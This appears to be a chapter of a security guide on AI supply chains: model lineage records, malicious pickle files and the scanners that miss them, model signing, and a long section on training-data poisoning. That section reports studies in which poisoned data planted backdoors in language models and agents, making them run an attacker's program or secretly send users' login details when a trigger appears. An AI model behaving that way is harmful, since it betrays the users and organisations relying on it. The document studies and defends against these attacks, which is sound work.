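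The required fields easily earn full marks because they describe the record rather than the model: the name and version of the file format, a serial number, and the version of the record. The tool fills them in itself, so any valid record starts with 20 points. The model card, the publisher's own account of a model's training, purpose and limitations, has the largest weight and the lowest coverage. Only 38,542 models (39.35%) had a declared dataset, and 16.74% had any information about technical limitations.

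Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. The published field-by-field results include neither a hash of the model file nor the name of a parent model. A record could therefore score well and still be useless for the trace described above.

Some of the gaps probably come from the tool. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, but it seems unlikely that so many public pages all lack one. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's methods may affect which fields appear. Rajbahadur and colleagues report an industrial trial in which a multinational software company could automatically fill only 40% of the SPDX fields for other companies' models by searching public pages and databases. People would have to find the rest or ask the supplier.

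### Missing and false information

Suppliers have little reason to provide that information unless customers demand it. A machine-learning engineer at a start-up told Rajbahadur and colleagues that the firm usually put documentation last and then lost a lot of time explaining its work. Larger companies may have the information but choose not to share it. According to Friedman and Leiserson, many makers of the biggest commercial models treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets, so these details are often missing for the most widely used models.

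One proposal is for customers to use their purchasing power. A customer could first require a supplier to keep an internal record of its components and answer questions about them, then require a full bill of materials once the industry agrees on what it should contain. The payment-card industry's security standard already requires companies to keep an inventory of software components, without prescribing its format. An amendment submitted to the US House Rules Committee in June 2026 would go further by giving the Department of Defense a machine-readable bill of materials for AI systems within 48 hours of a request. Such demands can work for a government department, but a mid-sized retailer has little leverage over a large AI company.

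A supplier could also make a false declaration. If it keeps its records private, the customer has to take its word that they exist. Friedman and Leiserson reply that contract law and penalties for false claims discourage lying, and that a bill of materials makes lies easier to prove, since a component missing from the list can itself be a breach of contract. This helps mainly after someone discovers the discrepancy, and a hidden parent model can be hard to discover because a fine-tuned model's hash doesn't reveal which model it was built from.

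Signed records produced during training address this more directly. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which records the datasets, computing environment and file hashes during training and digitally signs the record, so nobody has to reconstruct the details from memory. Other systems, including Laminator and AICert, use hardware security features to authenticate the record, which makes it harder for the developer to falsify.

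A signature can't show that the model is safe. If an attacker had already planted examples in the retailer's conversations, a signed record would correctly name the dataset without revealing that it was poisoned. Business Today also objects that signing shifts the buyer's trust from the model to whoever signed the record. An auditor can often check ordinary software by rebuilding it from source code and comparing hashes, but this usually doesn't work for models because two training runs with the same data usually produce different weights. Signing is still useful for lineage, because the buyer needs to trust only the training service and its hardware, not every later statement from the developer.

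The G7 working group says that a bill of materials is not sufficient by itself and that organisations need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. The retailer would need a program that compares every new security warning with the hashes and lineage entries in its records and alerts the system's owner to a match. The records also have to be current. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that a list of components can't capture what a system is doing at a given moment, especially when it creates agents for a single task and then shuts them down.

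### Chinese models under other names

In March 2026 Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2. It disclosed only later that it had built the model on Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Until then, a customer who wanted to avoid Chinese models, or to act on a security warning about Kimi, could not tell from the name that Composer 2 was built on Kimi.

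In April 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees launched an investigation involving three companies, including Anysphere. Their November report, from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China, warns that a company can download a model, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The chairmen compare this with the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which cost billions of dollars to remove, and argue that altered copies of a model are far harder to locate than radios on masts.

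The number of such copies is unknown. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. In August 2026, 60% of its American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figures exclude models that companies run on their own servers, and the ability to do this is one of the main reasons to choose an open-weight model.

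Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the chairmen want to prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. To comply, a contractor would have to know the lineage of every model it used, including those inside products it had bought. The government would also have to decide whether a Chinese model still counts as Chinese after an American company retrains it.

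Uren finds the report vague about the specific dangers, and argues that companies should guard against hidden flaws in any model, wherever it comes from. One of the three companies, the delivery firm DoorDash, said it checks model files by hash, allows only secure file formats and treats the models' outputs as untrusted. These precautions are sensible for American models too. A model's country of origin is not evidence of tampering, but knowing its lineage is still useful, because a company can't act on a warning about Kimi unless it knows it uses a descendant of Kimi.

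Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model in its customer-service agent. It told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved US providers, which keep its data separate and protected. This addresses the risk of customer data reaching China, but it wouldn't remove a backdoor from the weights, which are the same on any server. Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials have discussed making companies publish their use of Chinese models on their websites. A notice that named only the model's maker would be enough for a customer who objects to Chinese technology in general. A customer checking whether a particular security warning applied would also need the model's version and preferably its hash.

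## Checking that model files are authentic and safe to load

Suppose the retailer wants to replace its assistant's model with a newer open-weight one from a public website. The downloaded file could contain a program that runs when someone opens it and steals passwords or gives an attacker control of the machine. It could also be safe to open but contain different weights from the ones the publisher released, so that the model behaves as an attacker wants. These dangers need separate checks, because a correctly signed file can still run malicious code, and using a file that can't run code doesn't rule out replaced weights.

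### How opening a model file can run a program

Python's pickle format stores a model as a series of instructions for rebuilding it, which Python carries out when it loads the file. Most of them do routine work, such as creating a list of numbers, but one type imports any function by name, and another calls that function with values stored in the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file that imports the function for running operating-system commands and calls it with a command the attacker chose. The command runs during loading, with the permissions of whoever opened the file. The remaining instructions can still rebuild a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

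Pickle is popular because it can store almost any Python object and because PyTorch, the main toolkit for building models, uses it. The safetensors format, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the weights. It has no instruction for calling a function, so the software that loads it only copies numbers into memory. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent security audits have supported safetensors' reputation as safe, but an attacker can still replace the weights in a file.

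A download can still contain code when the user chooses safetensors. Publishers often keep an old pickle copy beside the safetensors version, and some fine-tuned models come with an extra pickle file that records the training settings. A model with an unusual design may also need its own Python files, which the loading software runs if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, found such custom code in 36,697 (1.74%) of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, the folders in which publishers share model files.

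Pickle seems to be less common in new models. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The first figure includes repositories of any age, so the difference doesn't mean that publishers have removed their old files. In the earlier study, repositories that offered only pickle versions still had over 400 million downloads a month.

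### What file scanners look for and miss

A scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without carrying them out and looks for functions that a model shouldn't need. ModelScan uses a list of forbidden functions, Fickling a list of permitted ones, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, a combination. Qin and colleagues tested all three, along with their own scanner, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files:

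| Scanner | Files it could scan | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

The last two columns count only the files that each scanner could read, which makes the older scanners look better than they are. Seven of the malicious files had packaging that none of the three older scanners could open, although ordinary model-loading software could. An organisation should therefore treat a failed scan as a reason to reject a file.

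Attackers can also disguise the function they want to call. Python keeps a table of short codes that stand for functions, and a malicious file can change the table so that a code stands for the function that runs commands, then use that code. ModelScan read both test files of this kind and flagged neither. In the test by Kellas and colleagues, ModelScan missed 9 of 84 malicious files. Five used dangerous functions that weren't on its list, three loaded more malicious code from elsewhere, and one hid its code after a marker where the scanner stopped reading.

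False alarms are common because harmless models and attacks use some of the same functions. One of them, `getattr`, fetches part of an object by name, and the popular YOLO image-recognition models need it to load. Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 files in their survey that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", most of them YOLO models, and found none malicious. Another 2,998 files, about a third of those with scan results, had a "caution" label, which users will probably learn to ignore.

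DITTO reduces false alarms by working out how a file would use each suspicious function and using a language model to judge whether that use looks malicious. Its accuracy depends on the language model. It missed 24 of the 92 malicious test files with GPT-4.1-nano but made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. Qin and colleagues built both the scanner and the test collection, so DITTO may do worse on other files. An attacker could also write text in the file to mislead the language model, although this failed in the one preliminary test reported.

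A loader can also restrict what a file can do while it loads. PyTorch's "weights-only" loader permits a short list of functions and has been the default since version 2.6. In Kellas and colleagues' test, it stopped all 84 malicious files but also rejected 95 of 252 harmless ones (37.7%). Some software libraries switch it off so that their own models will load. The researchers' alternative, PickleBall, uses a library's source code to identify which functions its models need. It also stopped every malicious file, and it rejected 51 harmless ones (20.2%). The retailer has little reason to accept the risk of a looser loader, since most leading open-weight language models are available in the safetensors format.

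### How common malicious files are

Malicious files appear to be rare. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a test that ran 77,974 Hugging Face models updated in 2025 and flagged 23 as suspicious, or about 1 in 3,400. The test left out models that needed extra software to run, and a suspicious model isn't necessarily malicious. But Kellas and colleagues cite earlier discoveries of models that stole login details or let an attacker send commands to the victim's machine, and a study that found the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year.

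Because malicious files are so rare, most alarms will be false. If PickleScan flagged harmless models among those 77,974 at the rate in the table, it would raise about 22,000 false alarms, compared with 23 suspicious models. The comparison is rough because some of the models don't use pickle, but it shows why an organisation needs someone who can investigate alarms as well as a scanner.

It also means that counts of "vulnerable" models need care. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) took 16,977 models flagged in a security company's database and found references to 3,757 of them in public code on GitHub. The model referenced most often was a test model that developers use to check their software. The flagged models also include YOLO11, which Qin and colleagues judged harmless.

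### Signing and verifying a model

Scanning can't reveal whether someone has replaced the weights, because any set of numbers is a valid model file. For that, the retailer needs the publisher to sign the model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has developed a standard way to do this, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. It works as follows:

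1. The publisher computes a hash of each file in the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads.
2. It puts the file names and hashes in a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the list with a private key, a secret value that only the publisher should have.
4. It publishes the signature in a separate file beside the model, without changing the model's own files.
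5. The retailer downloads everything and uses the publisher's public key or certificate to check the signature. The public key can check signatures but can't create them.
6. The retailer recomputes the hash of each file and compares it with the list. If any hash differs, it rejects the model.

Replacing the weights would change their hash, and editing the list of hashes to match would invalidate its signature. Signing the whole list also prevents someone from combining files from different releases, which could happen if each file were signed separately.

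In step 5, the retailer must check that the signature belongs to the right publisher. Anyone can alter a model and sign it with their own key, and the signature will be mathematically valid. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* therefore lists the certificate fingerprints (short values that identify each certificate) that users should see when they verify Granite models.

Anyone who steals a publisher's private key can sign malicious models in the publisher's name. The signing service Sigstore reduces this risk by having the publisher sign in to an account and then issuing a key that works only briefly. It also records each signing in a public log, as *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains. The publisher no longer has to guard a long-lived key, but an attacker who takes over the account can still sign models.

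A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that changes a model's templates, such as the text the software adds to each question, but not the signed weights. Signing every file and verifying them all when the model runs would prevent the attack, but this is rare on open model hubs, the public sites for sharing models. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends checking the signature straight after download and ideally again just before loading, because someone could alter the stored copy in between.

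A valid signature shows who issued the files and that nobody has changed them since, but it doesn't show that the issuer trained the model honestly. Only tests of the model itself could reveal a backdoor added before the issuer signed the files.

### Signed statements about how a model was built

A publisher can also sign a statement about how it produced a model. The best-known framework for such statements is SLSA, which began at Google as a way to protect ordinary software. An SLSA statement records who or what built the software, the instructions and settings used, and the hashes of the components that went into it. For a fine-tuned model, it could name the training service and give the hashes of the original model and the dataset. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) describes SLSA's four levels as ranging from no record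 at all to a build system that resists tampering.

With such a statement, the retailer could automatically reject any model derived from a dataset it distrusts. As CoSAI points out, a customer who discovers a false claim in a statement can stop trusting its signer, but by then the customer has already accepted the first model. OpenSSF's signing tool didn't support these statements when CoSAI published its guidance in September 2025, although the tool's developers planned to add support.

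### Who signs models

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its model signing tool in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*) and published the specification that June. In *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA says that since March 2025 it has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. One of its examples is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. A customer can use NVIDIA's signature to check that the files are the ones NVIDIA released, but still has to trust that NVIDIA obtained the right files from Meta.

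IBM signs its Granite language models but calls signing an "experimental feature" that may change. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has tried signing each model automatically under the uploader's account, so publishers don't have to learn a new tool. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) presents this as an experiment that other hubs could copy. Siddiq and colleagues report that, as of October 2025, Hugging Face's safeguards included automated scans, warnings and badges for verified publishers. A badge helps users avoid an impostor's page but doesn't protect them if someone has taken over the real publisher's account.

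Few developers seem to verify the models they download. Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,156 program files that used flagged models and found no checks of a model's origin in any of the recurring code patterns. Some developers had enabled `trust_remote_code` in the same line that loaded the flagged model. The study wouldn't detect any checks a company made at an earlier stage, but the result suggests that signatures will do little good unless the loading software checks them automatically.

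### The Ultralytics compromise

Ultralytics publishes the YOLO models and a widely used Python package for running them. In December 2024, attackers released malicious versions of the package. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, give the sequence of events:

1. The attackers exploited a template injection flaw, a weakness that lets an outsider's text become part of a command that a system runs.
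2. They used it to publish versions of the package that secretly installed cryptocurrency miners, programs that use the victim's computer to earn money for someone else.
3. Users noticed a discrepancy in the package on PyPI, the public site for Python packages, and reported it on GitHub.
4. Developers of other products that relied on the package, including the image-generation program ComfyUI, found miners running in their own applications and raised separate warnings.
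5. Developers used the main discussion, which grew to more than 150 contributions, to work out what had happened and share ways to deal with it.

Scanning model files wouldn't have helped, because the malicious code was in the software that loads the models. Scanners flag harmless YOLO models as dangerous, but this attack came through a package that many users would have installed without checking it. Automatic signing might not have helped either, since an attacker who controls the publishing system can use it to put a valid signature on a malicious release. Users who had pinned the package to an earlier version would have avoided the miners. The retailer should therefore apply the same admission checks to packages as to models.

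### Admitting a downloaded model

An organisation can combine these checks into a procedure that every downloaded model must pass before anyone uses it. CoSAI recommends a written deployment policy listing the signers the organisation trusts and the file formats it allows. The retailer's policy might accept safetensors files from six named publishers and require a security specialist to approve anything else.

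The procedure starts when a developer requests a model from a named publisher. The developer also specifies an exact version, which is called pinning, preferably using the identifier that the hub gives to one particular set of files. If the retailer's software requested the "latest" version instead, an attacker who took over the publisher's account could replace the model without anyone at the retailer approving the change.

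The retailer then downloads the model into quarantine, a separate machine with no company passwords and no access to customer data. It downloads only the files it needs, leaving out any spare pickle copies, and verifies the signature. If the publisher doesn't sign its models, the retailer can compare the files with a hash the publisher has posted elsewhere. A hash on the download page is weaker evidence, because anyone who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too.

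Next, the retailer scans the files, even if the hub has already done so. Of the 9,544 pickle files in Qin and colleagues' survey, 685 (about 7%) had no valid scan result on Hugging Face, so a file without a warning may not have been scanned. Someone also needs to read any custom Python code, since automated tools are a poor substitute. When Siddiq and colleagues searched custom code on Hugging Face for known malware patterns, 83% of the matches were for a 3D graphics file format. The retailer then loads the model in quarantine with outside connections blocked and watches for attempts to open a connection or read unrelated files, neither of which should be necessary to load a model.

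If the model passes, a named person approves it. The approval record includes the version, hashes, signer, scan results and any exceptions to the policy. The retailer then copies the relevant details into its inventory and bill of materials. Each exception should have an expiry date, because without one a temporary decision to allow a pickle file may last for years.

Finally, the retailer copies the approved files to a private registry, its own store of models. The retailer's live servers can load models only from this registry and have no access to public hubs, so a developer can't skip the procedure by changing one line of code. The servers check the hashes each time they load the model. If the publisher later changes or deletes the original, the retailer's copy stays the same, but someone at the retailer still has to watch for security warnings about the model.

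The retailer can't run any of these checks on its hosted translation service. It can only ask the supplier whether it verifies models before loading them and who is allowed to replace them.

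## How training data poisoning works and how much of it is needed

An attacker can poison a language model's training data without access to the publisher's computers, because much of that data comes from public web pages, and anyone can add text to many of those pages. A publisher can therefore sign a model without knowing that an attacker planted some of its training text.

### How poisoned examples change a model

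A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The training software shows the model a passage, compares its prediction with the token that comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely in future. It does the same with a poisoned passage, so the attacker has nothing more to do once the passage is in the dataset.

Clean examples can cancel out poisoned ones on the same subject. If an attacker adds ten reviews claiming that a popular kettle catches fire, thousands of ordinary reviews push the model's weights the other way. But if the attacker's passages all contain an invented order reference, no clean passage mentions it, so none counteracts what the model learns from the poisoned ones. This probably helps to explain why a backdoor can need so little poisoned data, and why adding clean data does little to prevent one.

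Poisoned data can enter at different stages of training. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on a huge, general collection of text. In post-training, the developer uses smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The retailer's fine-tuning on customer conversations comes after both.

### Three aims

Some attackers may only want to make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. They corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and compared the result with a clean model of the same design:

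perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

C and a are fitted to the results, and both change with the model's size and the length of training. If a were 1, halving the poisoned share would halve the damage. General damage therefore depends on the percentage of poisoned data, and adding clean data reduces it.

A second aim is to give the model a particular false belief or bias. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, their largest model favoured the chosen company in 71.5% of new comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. With 0.001% poisoned, it still did so in 63.7%.

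Poisoning can also cause a bias that affects only some users. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on ordinary examples mixed with a few toxic replies to prompts in African American Vernacular English. About 40 poisoned examples among 4,000 clean ones made a model's replies to that dialect markedly more toxic, while its replies to standard American English changed comparatively little. A test written only in standard English would probably have missed the problem.

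The third aim is a backdoor, which ordinary tests are even less likely to reveal. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the largest backdoored models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model of the same size.

### Ways into the training data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known demonstration that outsiders can tamper with large datasets. It examined ten popular image datasets that contained web addresses and captions or labels, so users had to download the images themselves. Some addresses were on expired domains, which anyone could buy and use to host different images. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large datasets.

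They also described a weakness in datasets built from Wikipedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but the site's official copying process went through articles in a predictable order. A false edit made just before an article was copied would stay in the copy even after volunteers removed it from the site.

Six of the ten datasets have since adopted hashes, so a downloader can reject an image that has changed since the dataset's makers recorded it. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset for language models, according to Graf and colleagues, which limits its importance. Nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl, a regularly updated public copy of much of the web.

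Graf and colleagues therefore looked at a route into ordinary websites, which is to post comments on them. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted text into saved copies of pages and ran the copies through the software used to prepare Dolma 3. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. When they replaced the comments with their own text, 71.9% of it survived the step that extracts plain text from a page, and 5.5% of what remained got through the filters for length, repetition, language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page would succeed was therefore:

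0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The same analysis ruled out online advertisements as a route, because their text doesn't appear in the saved pages.

Fine-tuning data comes from fewer people, which gives each of them more influence. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out that companies often obtain this data from outside contractors, who could include an attacker. Abbas and colleagues note that the makers of shared fine-tuning sets often compile them from user submissions or paid crowd work, so these sets carry a similar risk.

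Attackers can also poison a model through user feedback. Many developers ask people which of two answers is better and train the model towards the preferred one. Abbas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a dishonest rater reversed selected preferences, which taught a model to give unusually long answers whenever a trigger word appeared. The retailer would be exposed to this attack if it retrained its assistant on customers' thumbs-up ratings.

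The retailer's own conversations are somewhat harder for a customer to poison, because staff wrote the replies that the assistant learns to imitate. But a contractor who cleans or rewrites the conversations can change both the customers' messages and the staff replies.

### The 72-model experiment

Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which implied that larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption by training models from scratch with a fixed number of poisoned documents.

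The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. This gave eight combinations of model and dataset. They tried each with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and repeated every run with three random seeds, numbers that vary the chance elements of training:

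8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. To test it, the researchers gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was noticeably worse at that level.

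At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. With 250 or 500, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Anthropic's charts show that the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models both changed abruptly after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, although the larger model had trained on almost twice as much clean text by then.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the total amount of poison was tiny:

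250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens
420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's standard dataset of 12 billion tokens. The attack worked in both cases, although the poisoned share differed by a factor of about 22.

Souly and colleagues tested whether this was limited to gibberish in an experiment that needed less compute. They taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

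### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The attack that made GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German passed an 80% success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes.

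They fitted an equation to the GPT-3.5-turbo results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Under this equation, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to achieve the same success rate when there are 100,000 training examples instead of 1,000. The researchers warn that other equations could fit the results almost as well, so this one is more useful as evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed depends only weakly on the amount of training data than for predicting a particular attack.

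The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights. When Souly and colleagues raised GPT-3.5-turbo's learning-rate setting from 1 to 16, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20.

### What the 250-document result leaves open

The largest model in the main experiment had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier models. The pattern held across a twentyfold range of model sizes, which is a reason to expect it to hold for somewhat larger models, but nobody has published a comparable test on a frontier model.

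An attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset, which the researchers could do directly. At the 0.13% success rate that Graf and colleagues estimate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 into a training set. Most of those pages would have no comment section, so the attacker would post far fewer than 190,000 comments. Graf and colleagues think an attacker could post enough comments by automating the process.

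Their calculation may still overestimate how easily an attacker could succeed. Their comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain much less poisoned text than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of false claims about companies. But they tested only one set of filters, and other developers' filters may be weaker.

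Anthropic argues that the attacker's main difficulty was always getting access to the dataset. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could already make that page longer, so knowing that 250 documents are enough doesn't help them much. This argument is reasonable for pretraining but less reassuring for fine-tuning, where a single contractor may supply hundreds of examples.

### Harmful behaviour seems to need more poison

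Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy, and the result would mostly be a nuisance. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues published a test of a much more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an AI agent download and run an attacker's program. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer.

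With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, the attack worked well when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name. The 4-billion-parameter model issued the malicious command in 50.9% of individual attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. This at-least-once rate was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the smallest. A rare string of symbols in text the agent would read was a much weaker trigger and reached only 10.5% on the largest model.

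But 0.1% of this dataset was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents, the backdoor never worked. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, it worked on 1.4% of requests to the 4-billion-parameter model. Those 2,500 short documents contained roughly 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that had reliably produced gibberish. Hu and colleagues ran each of these smaller tests only once, and the results are too erratic to show whether the number of documents or their share of the data mattered more.

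Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that a more complicated behaviour needs more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to send the user's login details to an attacker, without mentioning it, once the system date reached 2026. Across 161 training runs with different amounts of clean and poisoned data, the agent never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples and often learned it from about 1,000 or more. 750 examples weren't enough even when they made up 49% of the data, so here too the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share.

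| Experiment | Behaviour | Not enough | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 100 documents | 250 documents |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo | Switching to German | Varied with the learning rate | 50 to 90 examples at the usual setting |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | Secretly sending login details | Fewer than 750 examples | Usually about 1,000 examples |
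| Hu and colleagues, pretraining | Running an attacker's program | 250 documents | About 500,000 documents, with the file-path trigger |

These experiments used different models and definitions of success, so the table can't show exactly how many poisoned documents each behaviour requires, but it does show that 250 isn't a general threshold. No one has established the smallest number needed for the most dangerous behaviour in the table, because Hu and colleagues tested few amounts between 2,500 and 500,000 documents.

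### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A backdoor planted in pretraining is useful to an attacker only if it survives whatever the developer does next. In some of Souly and colleagues' tests, further training on clean data weakened the backdoor. When they trained Llama on all the poisoned examples first and then on about 100,000 clean ones, the attack success rate fell almost to zero. Further clean pretraining weakened the German backdoor more slowly, and how much it weakened depended on how the researchers had distributed the poisoned examples.

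They also tried training against the unwanted behaviour directly, with German questions answered in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and similar training nearly eliminated it in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. A real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to train against, so removing a backdoor would be harder in most real situations.

Other results conflict on whether clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, removes a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that it deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning that had worked more than 90% of the time. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived the same kind of training. Its success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% after fine-tuning on clean examples, 91.3% after preference training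 and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tested agents with up to 30 billion parameters. Clean fine-tuning weakened their backdoors, but reinforcement learning did not reliably remove what was left. In one 30-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, and the researchers could not establish why.

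One possible explanation is that later training mainly removes what it contradicts. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose, and clean examples of computer use did not contradict it. Documents that imitated a conversation with an agent were much less effective, reaching 3.2%, compared with 92.7% for the prose. A filter that checks only for suspicious transcripts would therefore miss the more effective prose documents.

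This explanation doesn't cover every result. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, training on general chat and safety examples removed most of the bias towards a company, although those examples presumably had little to do with aircraft or cars. The bias faded more in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor was stronger in them. Until somebody explains the difference, a developer can't assume that post-training will remove the effects of poisoning, and the retailer can't assume that fine-tuning a downloaded model will.

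### Evidence of real attacks

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. They looked for signs that anyone was exploiting the expired domains they had studied and found none. Souly, Graf, Hu and their colleagues all used poisoned data they had made themselves, so the evidence that the threat is serious still comes from experiments.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because a backdoored model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. Criminals also already use one method that can poison training data, which is buying expired domains. Carlini and colleagues describe how attackers had bought such domains, including those of defunct banks, for purposes such as spreading malware and stealing data.

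### Why a percentage limit gives false comfort

A fixed percentage limit on suspect data becomes less safe as the dataset grows. Suppose the retailer accepts a dataset if it believes that less than 1% of the conversations are suspect. With 5,000 conversations, this rule allows up to 50 poisoned ones, about the number at which GPT-3.5-turbo began to learn the switch to German. With 100,000 conversations, it allows up to 1,000, which was usually enough for Pallakonda and colleagues' credential-stealing backdoor.

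More clean data also makes the poison harder to find. If a dataset of 10,000 conversations contains 100 poisoned ones, a random check of 100 conversations has a 63% chance of including at least one. In a dataset of 100,000, that chance falls to about 10%, but the same 100 poisoned conversations may be almost as effective.

A fixed limit, such as 250 documents, wouldn't solve the problem either, because the number needed to poison a model varies with the behaviour and the training settings. A more useful measure is how many examples any one customer, contractor or website could have supplied. For the retailer, a contractor who edited 2,000 conversations is a greater concern than 2,000 customers who each wrote one.

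Imperfect filters are still worth having. If an attack needs 250 poisoned documents and a filter removes 99% of those it receives, the attacker has to put 25,000 into the unfiltered data, which is more expensive and easier to notice.

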